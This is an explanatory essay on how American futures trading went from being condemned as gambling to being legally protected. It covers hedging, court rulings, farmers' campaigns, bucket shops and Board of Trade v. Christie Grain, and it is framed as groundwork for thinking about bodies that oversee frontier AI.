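# How futures trading stopped being treated as gambling, and what that suggests for institutions that oversee frontier AI

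## What a futures contract is, and what legitimacy means

A futures contract is a standardized agreement, made on an exchange, to buy or sell a set amount of a good at a set price on a later date. In the United States, futures trading grew up around grain and centred on the Chicago Board of Trade (CBOT), which local merchants founded in 1848. In the late nineteenth century many American judges, farmers and legislators regarded futures trading as gambling, but by 1936 a federal statute protected it if it took place on an exchange under government supervision. The change has some practical relevance in 2026 because proposals for overseeing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) include an industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms.

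A futures contract looked like a bet because of how it works. Understanding how futures trading stopped being treated as gambling also requires a working idea of legitimacy, which is different from legality.

### Forwards and futures

Farmers and millers had long been able to agree in July on a price for wheat to be delivered in November. A private agreement for later delivery, on whatever terms the two parties choose, is a forward contract. In *Event Contracts Are a Step Too Far for Derivatives Regulation*, the legal scholar Beylin gives two differences between forwards and futures: a forward has bespoke terms, and it is only as good as the credit of the person who signed it. If the miller goes bankrupt in October, the farmer is left with unsold wheat and a claim against a bankrupt buyer. If the farmer wants to get out of the contract, he has to bargain with the miller, because hardly anyone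 else has a use for a contract to deliver 3,200 bushels to that particular mill.

CBOT dealt with the bespoke terms by fixing the grade of the grain, the quantity, and the place and month of delivery in its rules, which left only the price for buyer and seller to negotiate. May wheat contracts were then interchangeable, so a trader could sell to one person on Tuesday and buy from somebody else on Friday. The credit problem took longer to solve. The solution was the clearing house, a central body that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer.

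### A hedge, worked through

Suppose a grain merchant in Illinois buys 5,000 bushels of wheat in October for $4,500, or 90 cents a bushel, and plans to store it and sell it in February. Every one-cent fall in the price costs the merchant $50. On the same day, the merchant sells one futures contract in Chicago, a promise to deliver 5,000 bushels in May at 95 cents a bushel. (The extra five cents roughly covers storage, insurance, and interest until May.) In February the merchant sells the wheat to a miller and buys back a May contract. The outcomes below assume that the local price either falls or rises by 12 cents.

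| | Price falls | Price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant sells the wheat at | 78 cents | 102 cents |
| Result on the wheat | −$600 | +$600 |
| Merchant buys back the futures at | 82 cents | 106 cents |
| Result on the futures | +$650 | −$550 |
| Net | +$50 | +$50 |

This is called hedging, which means taking a futures position that gains when a price change hurts one's ordinary business. The merchant gives up the windfall in the right-hand column to escape the loss in the left-hand one. The remaining $50 comes from the gap between the local price and the Chicago futures price, which narrowed from five cents to four, and goes towards the cost of storage. Traders call that gap the basis, and the merchant still bears the risk that it will change. If a shortage of railway cars had pushed the local price down to 75 cents while Chicago stood at 82, the wheat would have lost $750 and the futures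 would have gained only $650. A hedge therefore replaces a large risk with a smaller one. Someone who needs grain later can hedge in the opposite direction, as in Beylin's example of a bakery that buys futures so that it gains on the contract if the price of wheat rises.

The merchant's February purchase ended the futures position by offset, which means making the opposite contract. The merchant had promised to deliver 5,000 bushels in May and now also had the right to receive the same amount, of the same grade, at the same place and time, so the two cancelled and only the difference in price remained to be paid. Most futures positions end this way. A trader who has not offset by May must deliver or accept real wheat, and that obligation keeps the futures price tied to the price of the grain. But an outsider who looked only at the futures side would have seen two parties name a price, wait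 four months, and exchange money but no wheat, just as they would have if they had been betting on the price of wheat.

Neither side pays for the wheat at the start. Each deposits margin, money to cover possible losses on the open position. Suppose the margin is 8 cents a bushel, or $400. If the futures price rises from 95 cents to 106, the merchant is down $550 on the contract, more than the deposit, and the broker will have demanded more money along the way. The merchant's wheat has gained $600 in value, but it is unsold, so the gain provides no cash to meet the broker's demand. A merchant who cannot find the money elsewhere loses the position, and its protection, at a bad moment, even if the hedge was sound.

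The other party to the October contract may have been a miller who wanted to fix the cost of spring grain, in which case both parties were hedging. It may just as well have been a Chicago dentist who had no connection with wheat but expected its price to rise. The dentist is speculating, which means taking a position to profit from a price change with no business exposure to offset. For $400 down, the dentist has a stake in $4,750 worth of wheat, and a price fall of a little over 8 percent is enough to wipe out the deposit. The dentist loses $650 in the table's falling market and gains $550 in its rising one. The miller's contract and the dentist's would be identical, so no one could tell from the document which of them was hedging, and this caused American courts a great deal of trouble.

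The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that has regulated these markets since the 1970s, reverses the gambling charge in an explanatory text, *The Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work*. A farmer who plants wheat is already betting that the price will not collapse before harvest, and selling a futures contract is a way out of the bet. This seems right for the farmer, but it doesn't justify the dentist's trading, which has to be defended by some service to other people, such as buying when the farmer wants to sell or helping to form a price that the whole grain trade can use.

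### Legitimacy

Studies of organizations usually start from the sociologist Mark Suchman's account of legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman 1995) distinguishes three forms by what they rest on. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on an audience's self-interest. The merchant in the example approves of futures because they save $600 in a bad winter. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that a practice is right, whoever gains by it. For the exchanges, the awkward question was whether anyone ought to be selling wheat they did not own. Cognitive legitimacy rests on a practice being easy to understand and, eventually, taken for granted. Readers confer it on wheat futures without noticing when they see the quotes in the business pages and move on to the next column.

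In all three forms, legitimacy is a belief that people hold about an activity. A trade with enemies in the legislature has legitimacy when the audiences that matter generally believe that it is proper and need not be suppressed.

Suchman's original definition also included the word "desirable", which he and a co-author later advised scholars to drop because it made legitimacy hard to distinguish from reputation and status. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, a chapter that Suchman co-wrote, replace the division into legitimate and illegitimate with four states: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. An organization is "proper" if someone has recently examined and approved it, and "accepted" if nobody is examining it. They treat acceptance as more secure, since an examination can always go badly, and observe that some regulators' scrutiny of prominent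 organizations may be a formality, with approval itself becoming a habit.

They also revive a distinction Hirsch and Andrews drew in 1984 between challenges to performance and challenges to values. A complaint that speculators had cornered the wheat market was a challenge to performance, which an exchange could in principle answer with better rules. The charge of gambling was a challenge to values. If selling wheat one does not have is simply a wager, an exchange does not answer the objection by running its wagers honestly.

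Legitimacy is different from legality, popularity and trust. Deephouse and colleagues point out that many people who happily buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds. If a bookie works in a town where such betting is a crime, he may still be popular, and his customers may trust him because he pays every winner the same evening. But his business is illegal, and most of the town doesn't see it as legitimate. The lottery is legal and most of the town accepts it as legitimate, even though its odds are worse.

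Legal businesses can lack legitimacy too. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites the social media companies, which let far more people reach an audience but still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the rules for public speech. Abiri uses "legitimacy" more narrowly than Suchman, to mean the belief among people subject to power that those who hold it do so rightfully. A trade needs legitimacy in Suchman's sense, and a body that makes rules for a trade also needs it in Abiri's.

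*Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, 2026) reports two survey experiments, with 1,866 participants in total, that varied the cues people received about an organization. How well the organization seemed to fit a familiar category predicted their judgments of its legitimacy more strongly and consistently than whether an authority had authorized or endorsed it. Surveys from the 2020s are weak evidence about Kansas farmers in the 1890s. But if those farmers judged in a similar way, their view of the Chicago exchange depended a good deal on whether they classed it with the grain trade or with the betting shops.

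### Self-regulation and capture

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a body, run or funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. CBOT was one for decades before any federal agency oversaw it. Its Illinois charter let it set rules for its members, and according to Beylin it built its trading and risk practices on that power. SROs still do some of the policing, and the CFTC (2020) lists working with them and with exchanges among the ways it combats manipulation.

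The usual worry about any such arrangement is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Scholars trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in his famous 1971 article. Stigler made a stronger claim in *The theory of economic regulation*, that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" from the start and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. The phrase "regulatory capture" usually describes a regulator that began by protecting the public. Stigler allowed for exceptions to his rule, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

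On Stigler's account, an industry wants four things from the state: money, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, and legally enforced price-fixing. Control over entry is usually worth more than money. In his example, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied refiners equally well. But every new refinery would have claimed a share of the cash, whereas the quotas went to refiners already in business. Voters would reject such a scheme in a direct and informed vote, but polling everyone on every question would be far too expensive, so they leave wide discretion to representatives.

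Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits wherever trucks competed with them, which was mostly on short hauls, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits for four-wheel trucks were higher where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer and where roads were better. Together these factors accounted for half of the variation among the states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only about a quarter, and the link with road quality was statistically weak. A state that only wanted to protect its highways would also consider road quality, so the results fit Stigler's theory but don't rule out the public-spirited explanation he was arguing against.

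State capture is a broader and more recent idea. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, studied the countries that emerged from the Soviet bloc, where officials were remaking property law, the courts and much else at once. They defined state capture as firms shaping the basic rules of the game through private payments to officials and politicians. They distinguished it from administrative corruption, such as bribing an inspector to overlook a rule, and from influence, which meant shaping the rules without paying anyone.

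Hellman and Kaufmann drew on a survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries, which asked managers whether private payments to people in parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or the political parties had affected their business. *State Capture in Transition*, their later evidence to a South African judicial inquiry, reported that in high-capture countries the capturing firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms, while the business sector as a whole grew less than half as fast as in low-capture countries. The survey relied on managers' own accounts of illicit payments, and capture may flourish in economies that are already doing badly, so the gap in growth cannot be attributed entirely to capture.

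Hellman and Kaufmann acknowledge their debt to Stigler but distinguish state capture from regulatory capture. Regulatory capture concerns the rules for a particular industry, while state capture extends to the laws and institutions that shape the state itself. The original definitions also differ on the means. Stigler's industries could get what they wanted through ordinary politics, whereas the post-Soviet firms paid bribes. If the members of an exchange openly lobby Congress for a favourable law without bribing anyone, Hellman and colleagues' 2000 definition classifies that as influence rather than state capture.

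Later writers have loosened the requirement. Kaufmann (2024), in *State Capture Matters*, stresses that capture is often legal, since captors may have written the relevant law themselves, and notes that many scholars now count politicians and parties among the captors. Dávid-Barrett (2023) defines capture as narrow interest groups taking control of the institutions and processes that make public policy and using them for their own ends. The definitions now share the idea that private interests shape the state's laws and decisions, beyond a single regulator. The looser definition covers more of what matters, but it makes cases harder to settle. An investigator can establish that a bribe was paid. Without a bribe, telling capture from successful lobbying requires judging whether the resulting law served the public, and Americans disagreed about that for half a century in the case of futures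 trading.

### Main events, 1848 to 1936

- 1848: founding of the Chicago Board of Trade
- 1859: CBOT's Illinois charter
- 1865: CBOT's first general rules for futures trading
- 1883: CBOT's first clearing arrangement
- 1892–93: the Hatch anti-option bill in Congress
- 1905: *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain & Stock Co.*
- 1921: Future Trading Act
- 1922: *Hill v. Wallace*; Grain Futures Act
- 1923: *Board of Trade v. Olsen*
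- 1925: Board of Trade Clearing Corporation
- 1936: Commodity Exchange Act

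## Why courts and farmers called futures trading gambling

A futures contract looked the same whether or not its holder dealt in the commodity, so American judges tried to separate trade from gambling by asking what the parties had intended. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Irwin v. Williar* (1884), a dispute over the debts of a flour mill in Brazil, Indiana, contains the best-known statement of this rule.

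In July 1877 Davis, one of the mill's two partners, began sending orders, some in cipher, to a firm of grain brokers in Baltimore. Over 53 days he sold 165,000 bushels of wheat for future delivery, for about $252,000. The partners' working capital never exceeded $4,000, and the mill, at its usual thirty barrels of flour a day, would have needed more than three years to grind that much wheat. The price rose, and the brokers bought and delivered about 40,000 bushels on Davis's account, settled the rest by paying the difference in price, and ended up $17,217.95 out of pocket. Davis died that October, so the brokers sued the surviving partner, Irwin, who lived in Pennsylvania and had apparently known nothing about the trades.

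### The intent-to-deliver rule

Irwin argued that Davis had no authority to make the sales, and that the sales were void because they were wagers. A jury sided with the brokers. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had in effect told the jurors that anyone who deals in grain also deals in futures. The justices did not decide whether Davis's sales were wagers, although Rose (2025), in *How Securities Trading Became Legally Not Gambling*, writes as if they had decided it. They set out the law on that question anyway, because it could easily come up again at the new trial.

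A person could validly promise to deliver wheat in August even if he owned none and could get it only by buying it in the market later. The promise was a wager if both parties intended, when they made it, that no wheat would change hands and that one would pay the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Such an agreement, called a contract for difference, was void. Whoever alleged gambling had to prove it, but jurors could infer the parties' intent from the circumstances, and the Court remarked that a series of trades like Davis's might be enough proof by itself. A broker who knowingly brought parties together to make such a wager was an accomplice and could not recover his commission or his losses.

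In England, a wager was unenforceable but not illegal, and a London stockbroker had recovered money from a client who never meant to take up his contracts. American courts generally treated wagers as illegal as well as unenforceable, and the justices cited decisions from Pennsylvania, Michigan, Illinois, Wisconsin, New York and Massachusetts.

This gave a losing customer a way to avoid paying his broker. By the custom of the Baltimore exchange, a broker traded in his own name, so he owed the other brokers whether or not his customer paid him. If the customer could persuade a jury that he and the broker had both known no grain would be delivered, the broker bore the loss.

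Brokers sometimes sued distant customers to recover their money. In *Rumsey v. Berry* (Supreme Judicial Court of Maine, 1876), members of the Chicago Board of Trade sued a man in Bangor over May wheat. In *Bartlett and Others v. Smith* (Circuit Court, D. Minnesota, 1882), the judge refused to help anyone who had knowingly advanced money to settle losses on illegal contracts. Other rulings protected the broker. *Clarke v. Foss et al* (District Court, W. D. Wisconsin, 1878) held that a customer's intention to gamble did not void a contract if he had kept it to himself. A customer's plea that he had been gambling therefore depended on what the broker had known, which might be hard to prove if the customer had done all his business by telegraph.

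### Why the rule fitted exchange trading badly

Every contract on an exchange obliged the seller to deliver, but few sellers did. The economist Joseph Santos reports in *Financial History* (2018) that CBOT figures for the 1870s show traders settled more than 90 percent of contracts by offset. Jacks, in *Populists v. Theorists*, puts delivery at 3 percent of trades. The New York lawyer Dewey explained in *Legislation Against Speculation and Gambling in the Forms of Trade* (1905) that a speculator was obliged to deliver but rarely meant to, knowing he could discharge the obligation by other means that were equivalent in theory.

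In *Kirkpatrick and Others v. Adams and Another* (1884), a case about cotton futures, the federal Circuit Court for the Western District of Tennessee judged a contract by what the parties had intended when they made it. The contract was valid if they had meant to trade real cotton, even if they later chose to settle the difference in price instead. It was void if they had never meant to trade real cotton, even if it gave them the option of delivery. One contract could therefore be lawful and another unlawful even if they had the same wording and ended the same way.

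The rule also applied to people whom nobody wanted to call gamblers. The Illinois merchant who sold May wheat in October, to protect himself against a fall in the price of grain he already owned, intended to buy the contract back in February. On a literal reading, he meant to settle a difference, just as the dentist did.

It was also unclear whose intentions counted. An exchange trade usually involved two customers and their two brokers, and the customers never met. The brokers then cancelled matching contracts among themselves. When the obligations ran in a circle through three or more brokers, they called this settling by a "ring", and each broker afterwards paired his customer with another buyer or seller. In *Irwin* the justices thought this changed a customer's rights so much that it could not bind a customer who had never heard of the custom. Judges were looking for a mutual understanding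 between people who had often never dealt with each other, so in practice they relied on what the customer and his own broker had understood.

Rose calls the result a legal fiction in which speculators learned to say they would take delivery and courts learned to believe them. That is a fair description of the speculators' intentions but a less accurate one of the contracts, which still bound anyone who failed to offset.

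### The farmers' case

As early as 1887, Marsh Murdock, editor of the *Wichita Daily Eagle*, saw the difficulty of judging a trade by the buyer's intentions. When a St. Louis newspaper called for a law against speculation, he asked how it would distinguish a miller who bought October wheat for his mill from one who bought it as a gamble. Less than two years later, he called the dealers thieves and claimed that without them wheat would fetch two dollars a bushel. McFarland (1942), who traced the Kansas campaign through its newspapers in *The Ingalls Amendment to the Sherman Anti-Trust Bill*, could only wonder why Murdock had changed his mind.

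Events had helped the campaign. In 1887 an Ohio banker ruined his bank and many of its depositors by trying to corner wheat, that is, to buy so much that people who had promised to deliver it would have to pay his price. In 1888 Benjamin Hutchinson succeeded. He started buying September wheat at 87 cents and made his last settlements at two dollars. Then in 1889 good harvests around the world pushed the Chicago price down to 74 cents by midsummer. McFarland does not think speculation caused the fall, but farmers with mortgages to pay blamed it anyway.

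Part of their complaint was moral. W. A. Peffer of the *Kansas Farmer* thought speculators were more dangerous than highway robbers, whom the law at least punished. Farmers objected that speculators grew nothing, sold what they did not own, and lived well on other people's work. This objection did not depend on whether futures trading affected the price of wheat.

The economic complaint was that futures trading moved the price of grain. Murdock argued in June 1889 that dealers were selling millions of bushels of "wind", which competed with real grain and lowered its price as a real harvest would. A witness told a House committee in 1892 that he and his fellow growers could offer 10,000 bushels after a year's labour, while any young man in Chicago with $250 could have his broker offer as much every minute.

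The volume of trading made this easy to believe. According to Jacks, wheat futures trading exceeded the annual crop in 1872 and reached nearly ten times the crop within the decade. Santos gives an average of 24 billion bushels of grain futures a year between 1884 and 1889, about eight times the grain that farmers marketed. The historian Jonathan Levy's "Contemplating Delivery" (2006) compares the futures trade of 1888 with that year's wheat crop of 415 million bushels. *Trading in Dreams*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of Levy's article, puts the trade at "perhaps 25,000 trillion bushels", which cannot be right, since it is sixty million times the crop. If "trillion" is a slip for "million", the figure becomes 25 billion bushels, which is sixty times the wheat crop and close to Santos's average for all grain.

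Farmers also objected to who held power over the crop and who got the money. Murdock wrote that Chicago was growing rich at the expense of the whole country. Many Kansas farmers refused to give township assessors their crop figures because they believed speculators would use them to force prices down, and the Farmers' Alliance, the most vigorous farm organization, tried to collect its own statistics. This grievance did not depend on which way prices moved. Hutchinson's corner had raised the price of wheat, and a rival Kansas paper, the *Atchison Champion*, said he had done the growers a favour, but a man who could double the price in a month could presumably also halve it.

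### The exchanges' reply

Defenders of futures trading answered the argument about wind wheat by pointing out that every sale of a futures contract has a buyer, so the market holds as much imaginary demand as imaginary supply. This is true, but it doesn't rule out an effect on prices, since purchases equal sales at any price, including one that heavy selling has pushed down. Their argument about the volume figures was stronger. Those figures count a bushel again each time someone trades it, so eight harvests could be traded in a year without eight harvests ever being on offer at once.

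They could also point out that their critics disagreed about how futures affected prices. Jacks repeats a story from the 1890s in which a national farmers' association condemned futures for lowering the price of wheat, and three weeks later a meeting of 500 millers condemned them for raising it.

The best argument of the exchanges' defenders was that futures let people hedge. Levy cites an elevator owner who told Congress in 1892 that he might have 100,000 bushels to sell on a day when buyers wanted 75,000, and that selling futures against the other 25,000 helped to keep him solvent. Senator Eustis of Louisiana made a similar argument about cotton planters, who could use futures to protect themselves against floods and bad seasons. The economist Holbrook Working (1963), in *Futures Markets Under Renewed Attack*, thought the defence of the exchanges had depended on this point. Leading economists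 also argued that speculation steadied prices, but they assumed, without proof, that the speculators knew what they were doing (a later section covers the evidence).

Dealers could use hedging to answer some of the farmers' complaints much better than others. Against the moral complaint, they could argue that somebody has to carry the risk of a falling price and that the speculator is paid for doing it. The economic complaint remained open, since a useful market can still misprice wheat. Hedging barely addressed the distributive complaint, because a farmer could accept that elevator owners needed futures and still object that a few men in Chicago could corner his crop.

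### The anti-option bills

Farmers' organizations wanted futures trading stopped, and Congress came close to stopping it with a tax. Early in 1890 Representative Butterworth of Ohio introduced a bill that defined a "future" as an agreement to sell and deliver farm goods that the seller did not yet own. Dealers would have had to pay $1,000 a year for a licence, post a $50,000 bond, report their trades weekly and pay 20 cents on every bushel of grain. The tax on a 5,000-bushel contract would have been $1,000, when the wheat itself might be worth less than $5,000.

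Senator Ingalls of Kansas, who faced re-election and a farmers' revolt, offered almost the same text as an amendment to the Sherman antitrust bill. He compared futures to the poker table and the faro bank. Senator Vest of Missouri complained that the tax was a police measure in disguise, since nobody expected it to raise money, and accused his colleagues of voting out of fear for a measure they disliked. The Senate accepted the amendment without a recorded vote, but Congress left it out of the final Sherman Act. Ingalls lost his seat to Peffer.

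In 1892 Representative Hatch of Missouri and Senator Washburn of Minnesota tried again with two tax bills. Jacks describes the Hatch bill as a 10 percent tax on futures transactions in grain and cotton, which would have driven out speculators but left farmers and manufacturers some room to hedge. Working calls the taxation "destructive", which seems more accurate. The tax on a $4,750 contract would have been $475, more than the whole margin on the trade in the earlier example, and hedgers cannot hedge if nobody will take the other side.

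The Hatch bill had broad support. The General Assembly of Maryland's *Session Laws, 1892* include a resolution urging Congress to pass it and protect farmers from "the greed and pernicious practices of gamblers". The exchanges and the big-city bankers protested, and some of the bankers predicted a panic. Both houses still passed a version, according to Santos in Financial History, but the bill failed on the technicalities of reconciling the two. The session was about to expire in 1893, so the House could finish the bill only by suspending its rules, which took a two-thirds majority. The motion won 172 votes to 124, according to Working, which was 26 short of two-thirds. In the next Congress a similar bill passed the House but not the Senate.

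The exchanges therefore survived in 1893 more because of the calendar than because of any argument about hedging. Santos adds that opponents of futures in these years wanted to outlaw the trade, and that regulating it was foreign to the politics of the time. Supervising the large traders might have met the complaint about power, but it was not an option. Higher farm prices after 1900 made the issue less heated, but it survived in the farm districts. When Representative Tincher of Kansas brought his own grain futures bill to the House floor, he reminded members, in the Congressional Record (1921), that a predecessor from his district had promised in 1896 to end all gambling in grain futures by law.

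## How the exchange separated itself from bucket shops and won in court

While Congress debated taxing futures out of existence, the Chicago Board of Trade was also fighting bucket shops, which sold something very like a futures contract for much less money. They took customers' bets on exchange prices without sending any order to the exchange. Bucket shops spread across the country from the late 1870s, and the Board spent about twenty-five years trying to close them. To get help from the courts, it had to show that its own members were doing something different, and for most of that time judges did not believe it.

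### How a bucket shop made money

In *Bryant and Another v. Western Union Tel. Co* (Circuit Court, D. Kentucky, 1883), Judge Barr used a Louisville shop's advertising pamphlet and the affidavits in the case to work out how the shop operated. It had a ticker, a telegraph machine that printed prices from the Chicago exchange within moments of the trades. A customer put down a margin, said whether he wanted to buy or sell, and got the last Chicago price, nominally for delivery in the next month or the one after. The shop itself took the other side of the trade. If the price moved against the customer by the full amount of his margin, the shop kept the money and the trade ended. If it moved his way, he could settle whenever he liked and collect the difference, minus a quarter of a cent a bushel that the shop called its commission.

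Barr objected to calling the quarter-cent a commission, because a commission pays an agent for dealing with someone else on the customer's behalf, and this shop dealt with no one else. He called the quarter-cent the odds that the customer gave on a bet.

Suppose a customer puts down $10 on 1,000 bushels, a margin of one cent a bushel, and plans to quit as soon as he is a cent ahead. If the price rises a cent first, he collects $7.50. If it falls a cent first, he loses $10. If the two are equally likely, he loses an average of $1.25 per bet, an eighth of his stake. Because the margin is so thin, an ordinary morning's trading in Chicago could settle the bet and let him make another.

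A shop with as many customers betting on a fall as on a rise could pay the winners out of the losers' money. If nearly everyone had bet on a rise and wheat then rose, the shop owed more than it had taken in. Beylin describes two ways shops avoided such losses. One was to move the price. A shop whose customers had bet a cent a bushel on a rise in 400,000 bushels would collect $4,000 from a one-cent dip. It could try to cause the dip by selling 50,000 real bushels on the exchange, and it would lose only $500 if it had to buy them back at a cent a bushel more. The other was to leave town, and a number of shops took fees while the market favoured them and then disappeared.

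A broker who sent orders to the exchange earned the same fee whether his customer won or lost. The historian Hochfelder (2006), in *Where the Common People Could Speculate*, calls brokers their customers' agents and bucket shops their customers' adversaries.

### Why people used them

Most customers could not see this difference. In either kind of office, they watched prices being posted on a board, put down margin, never handled any grain, and ended by paying or collecting the change in price. According to Hochfelder's *Partners in Crime*, the first bucket shops were small storefronts, typically in the vice districts of cities, but by 1900 the big ones had moved to the financial districts and made their offices look like brokers'. Some had become chains, such as the Coe Commission Company of Minneapolis, which specialized in grain prices and had 100 offices between Boston and Spokane.

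The shops also took smaller trades and charged lower fees than brokers. A contract on the exchange was usually for 5,000 bushels, and the $400 margin in the earlier example was far more than most people could afford, while a few dollars were enough for a bucket shop. At the Louisville shop a customer could not lose more than his margin, whereas a broker's customer could be taken to court for the rest, as the man in Bangor was. Haight and Freese, a chain that dealt mostly in New York stock prices, advertised to "THE MILLION" who could not afford an expensive broker. Korducki (2026), in *How Prediction Markets Got Their Start in 19th-Century America*, cites the historian Peter Knight's view that many customers thought exchange insiders were unfairly keeping the profits of speculation to themselves.

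Nobody reliably counted the bucket-shop trade. Anti-gambling reformers estimated in 1890 that there were 5,000 shops, and Knight gives an estimate that by 1889 customers were betting on a million shares a day, seven times the volume of the New York Stock Exchange. The exchanges believed the shops were hurting them. Hochfelder reports that the price of a CBOT seat had fallen from $2,500 to $800 by 1889 and attributes the fall to the shops, although the prospect of a heavy tax on futures trading, which Congress would soon consider, probably contributed too.

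### The fight over quotations

Bucket shops could not operate without prices from Chicago, so the Board tried to cut them off. In 1880 it asked the telegraph companies to stop serving them. In 1882 it renegotiated its telegraph contracts so that it could reject applications for its quotations. It then told Western Union, the largest of the companies, to cut off bucket shops starting January 1, 1883.

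Western Union was reluctant to comply. Its president told Congress in 1890 that just under half of the company's messages were "purely speculative", a category in which he included horse-racing odds. Its biggest customer in St. Louis was a large bucket shop. The shops also obtained injunctions, often without much difficulty, that forbade the companies to remove their tickers. The Louisville shop had got one from a local judge who heard only its side.

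The Board could also harm itself by restricting its prices too tightly. Grain dealers all over the country used them, and if they became hard to get, dealers might turn to prices from New York or St. Louis. The Board needed its prices to reach every respectable grain office and no bucket shops, even though anyone with a legitimate ticker could pass them on.

The exchange's president, Abner Wright, lost patience in August 1887 and threw two telegraph companies' instruments out of the building. That December he found the cables in the basement that connected the exchange to the police and fire departments, mistook them for a secret telegraph line, and had them cut with an axe.

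Other, slower methods that Beylin lists include using informants, tracing telegraph cables, and suing members who had sold prices to outsiders. In 1900 the major exchanges threatened to set up their own telegraph service. The following April the Board signed new contracts with Western Union and the Postal Telegraph Company. Anyone who wanted the continuous quotations now had to apply to the telegraph company, be investigated by the Board, and sign a contract promising not to use the prices for bets or pass them to people who would. Three days later the Board sued the Christie Grain & Stock Company of Kansas City, which was using the quotations without having signed.

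### Why judges refused to help

Hochfelder writes that from 1883 to 1903 judges uniformly ruled that there was little moral or economic difference between bucket-shop bets and trades on the exchange. This is slightly overstated, because Barr ruled against the Louisville shop on the grounds that it was a gambling business and that a private exchange could choose who received its prices. But Barr had to judge only the shop, and judges who examined the Board's own trading usually viewed it unfavorably.

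In Chicago, Chancellor Tuley, quoted in a note printed with the *Bryant* decision, thought the Board's moral concern was a pretence. The Board had complained in its own resolution that its quotations were going to people who did nothing to support it, so he concluded that the Board was trying to put down "competition, not immorality". He also thought that prices set in Chicago mattered so much to the public that the Board had no right to decide who could see them.

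An Illinois law of 1887, aimed at bucket shops, banned any place that permitted the "pretended buying or selling" of grain without an intention to receive or deliver it. Read literally, this described much of the trading in the Board's wheat pit. In one of the suits that followed, *Bd. of Trade of Chicago v. O'Dell Comm'n Co* (U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Southern Ohio, 1902), the defendants called the Board's president, William Warren, as a witness. He first said that his own firm took delivery of at least 10 percent of the grain it traded. When he checked his books, he found that he had bought 75,440,000 bushels in 1901 and received 3,145,000, or about 4 percent.

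The lawyer then asked him what a bucket shop was. Warren said it was a place where people dealt on price changes without any genuine transaction. The lawyer asked what would happen if two people made an exchange-style contract somewhere else and settled it by paying the difference. Warren replied that they couldn't make the same kind of contract elsewhere, because it would not be subject to the Board's rules. He may well have been right that the rules distinguished the Board's contracts, but he never explained how. Judge Thompson found that most of the Board's grain trades were "mere gambling transactions" and that a rule against gambling was no defence for an exchange that knew about the gambling and let it continue.

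The trial judge in the Christie suit sided with the Board, but the company appealed and won. In *Christie Grain & Stock Co. v. Board of Trade* (1903), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reviewed testimony from Warren and other members, whose estimates of deliveries ranged from 1 to 15 percent of trades. The court concluded that at least 85 percent of the dealing was illegal under the 1887 law. It held that the Board did not have "clean hands" because it was making money from prices produced by gambling, and it told the trial judge to dismiss the suit. Another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, reached the opposite result on the same question in a suit against a different firm and granted the Board its injunction.

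### *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain*

The Supreme Court ruled in the Board's favour on 8 May 1905, in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. Christie Grain*. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, noted near the beginning that the Board had failed to prove its opponents kept bucket shops, apart from what might be inferred from their refusal to sign the telegraph contract. Accounts of the case often omit this. Holmes thought the failure did not matter, because if the Board owned its quotations, nobody could take them without its permission, whatever the purpose.

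The remaining defence was that the Board itself kept "the greatest of bucket shops" and that anyone was therefore free to take its prices. Holmes first answered that Illinois, in chartering the Board in 1859, must have expected it to provide a market in future sales. As long as the state let the charter stand, he could not believe that the pits were illegal in themselves. His history was weak, because the Board wrote its first general rules for futures in 1865, and the legislature passed the bucket-shop law, which could take away a corporation's charter for a second offence, 28 years after granting the Board's.

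Holmes's treatment of delivery was much better. If two members held opposite contracts with each other for the same May wheat, the first could hand over a warehouse receipt in May and the second could hand it straight back. Canceling the contracts instead left both in exactly the same position. "Set-off has all the effects of delivery," Holmes wrote, and he regarded a circle of four traders as a more complicated case of the same thing.

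Treating set-off as delivery changed what the intent-to-deliver rule required. Under *Irwin v. Williar*, a trader who expected from the start to pay a difference in price risked having his contract treated as a wager. If set-off counts as delivery, he can expect to settle by set-off and still intend to perform his contract. But the argument works best for people who actually owe each other wheat. Holmes emphasized that the contracts in the pit were between members, and he said much less about the customer in a distant town whose order had led to them.

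Holmes also addressed the main evidence against the Board, the share of trades that ended in set-off. In a passage that Beylin reprints, he called a hedge serious business even if the trader offset it before delivery, so that share could not show how many trades had been wagers. His argument did not show how many trades were hedges. He said there was "no doubt" that a large part of the trading had serious business purposes, but he gave no figure.

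Holmes next pointed out that the quotations were of the greatest importance to business, and "not least, to the farmers". Tuley had started from the same fact and reached the opposite result, reasoning that the Board had no right to withhold prices that everyone depended on. The importance of the prices is a reason for the market to exist, but it isn't obviously a reason to let the Board choose who sees them.

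In the best-known passage, Holmes called speculation by competent men "the self-adjustment of society to the probable." He thought it helped to even out prices and provide for shortages. He admitted that weaker people would imitate the competent and ruin themselves, but believed that simple prohibition was a crude remedy that did more harm than good. He treated the benefits of speculation as well known and offered no evidence for them. Illinois legislators had considered the same harm in 1887 and prohibited at least some kinds of trading, so his appeal to the caution of legislatures was odd in this case.

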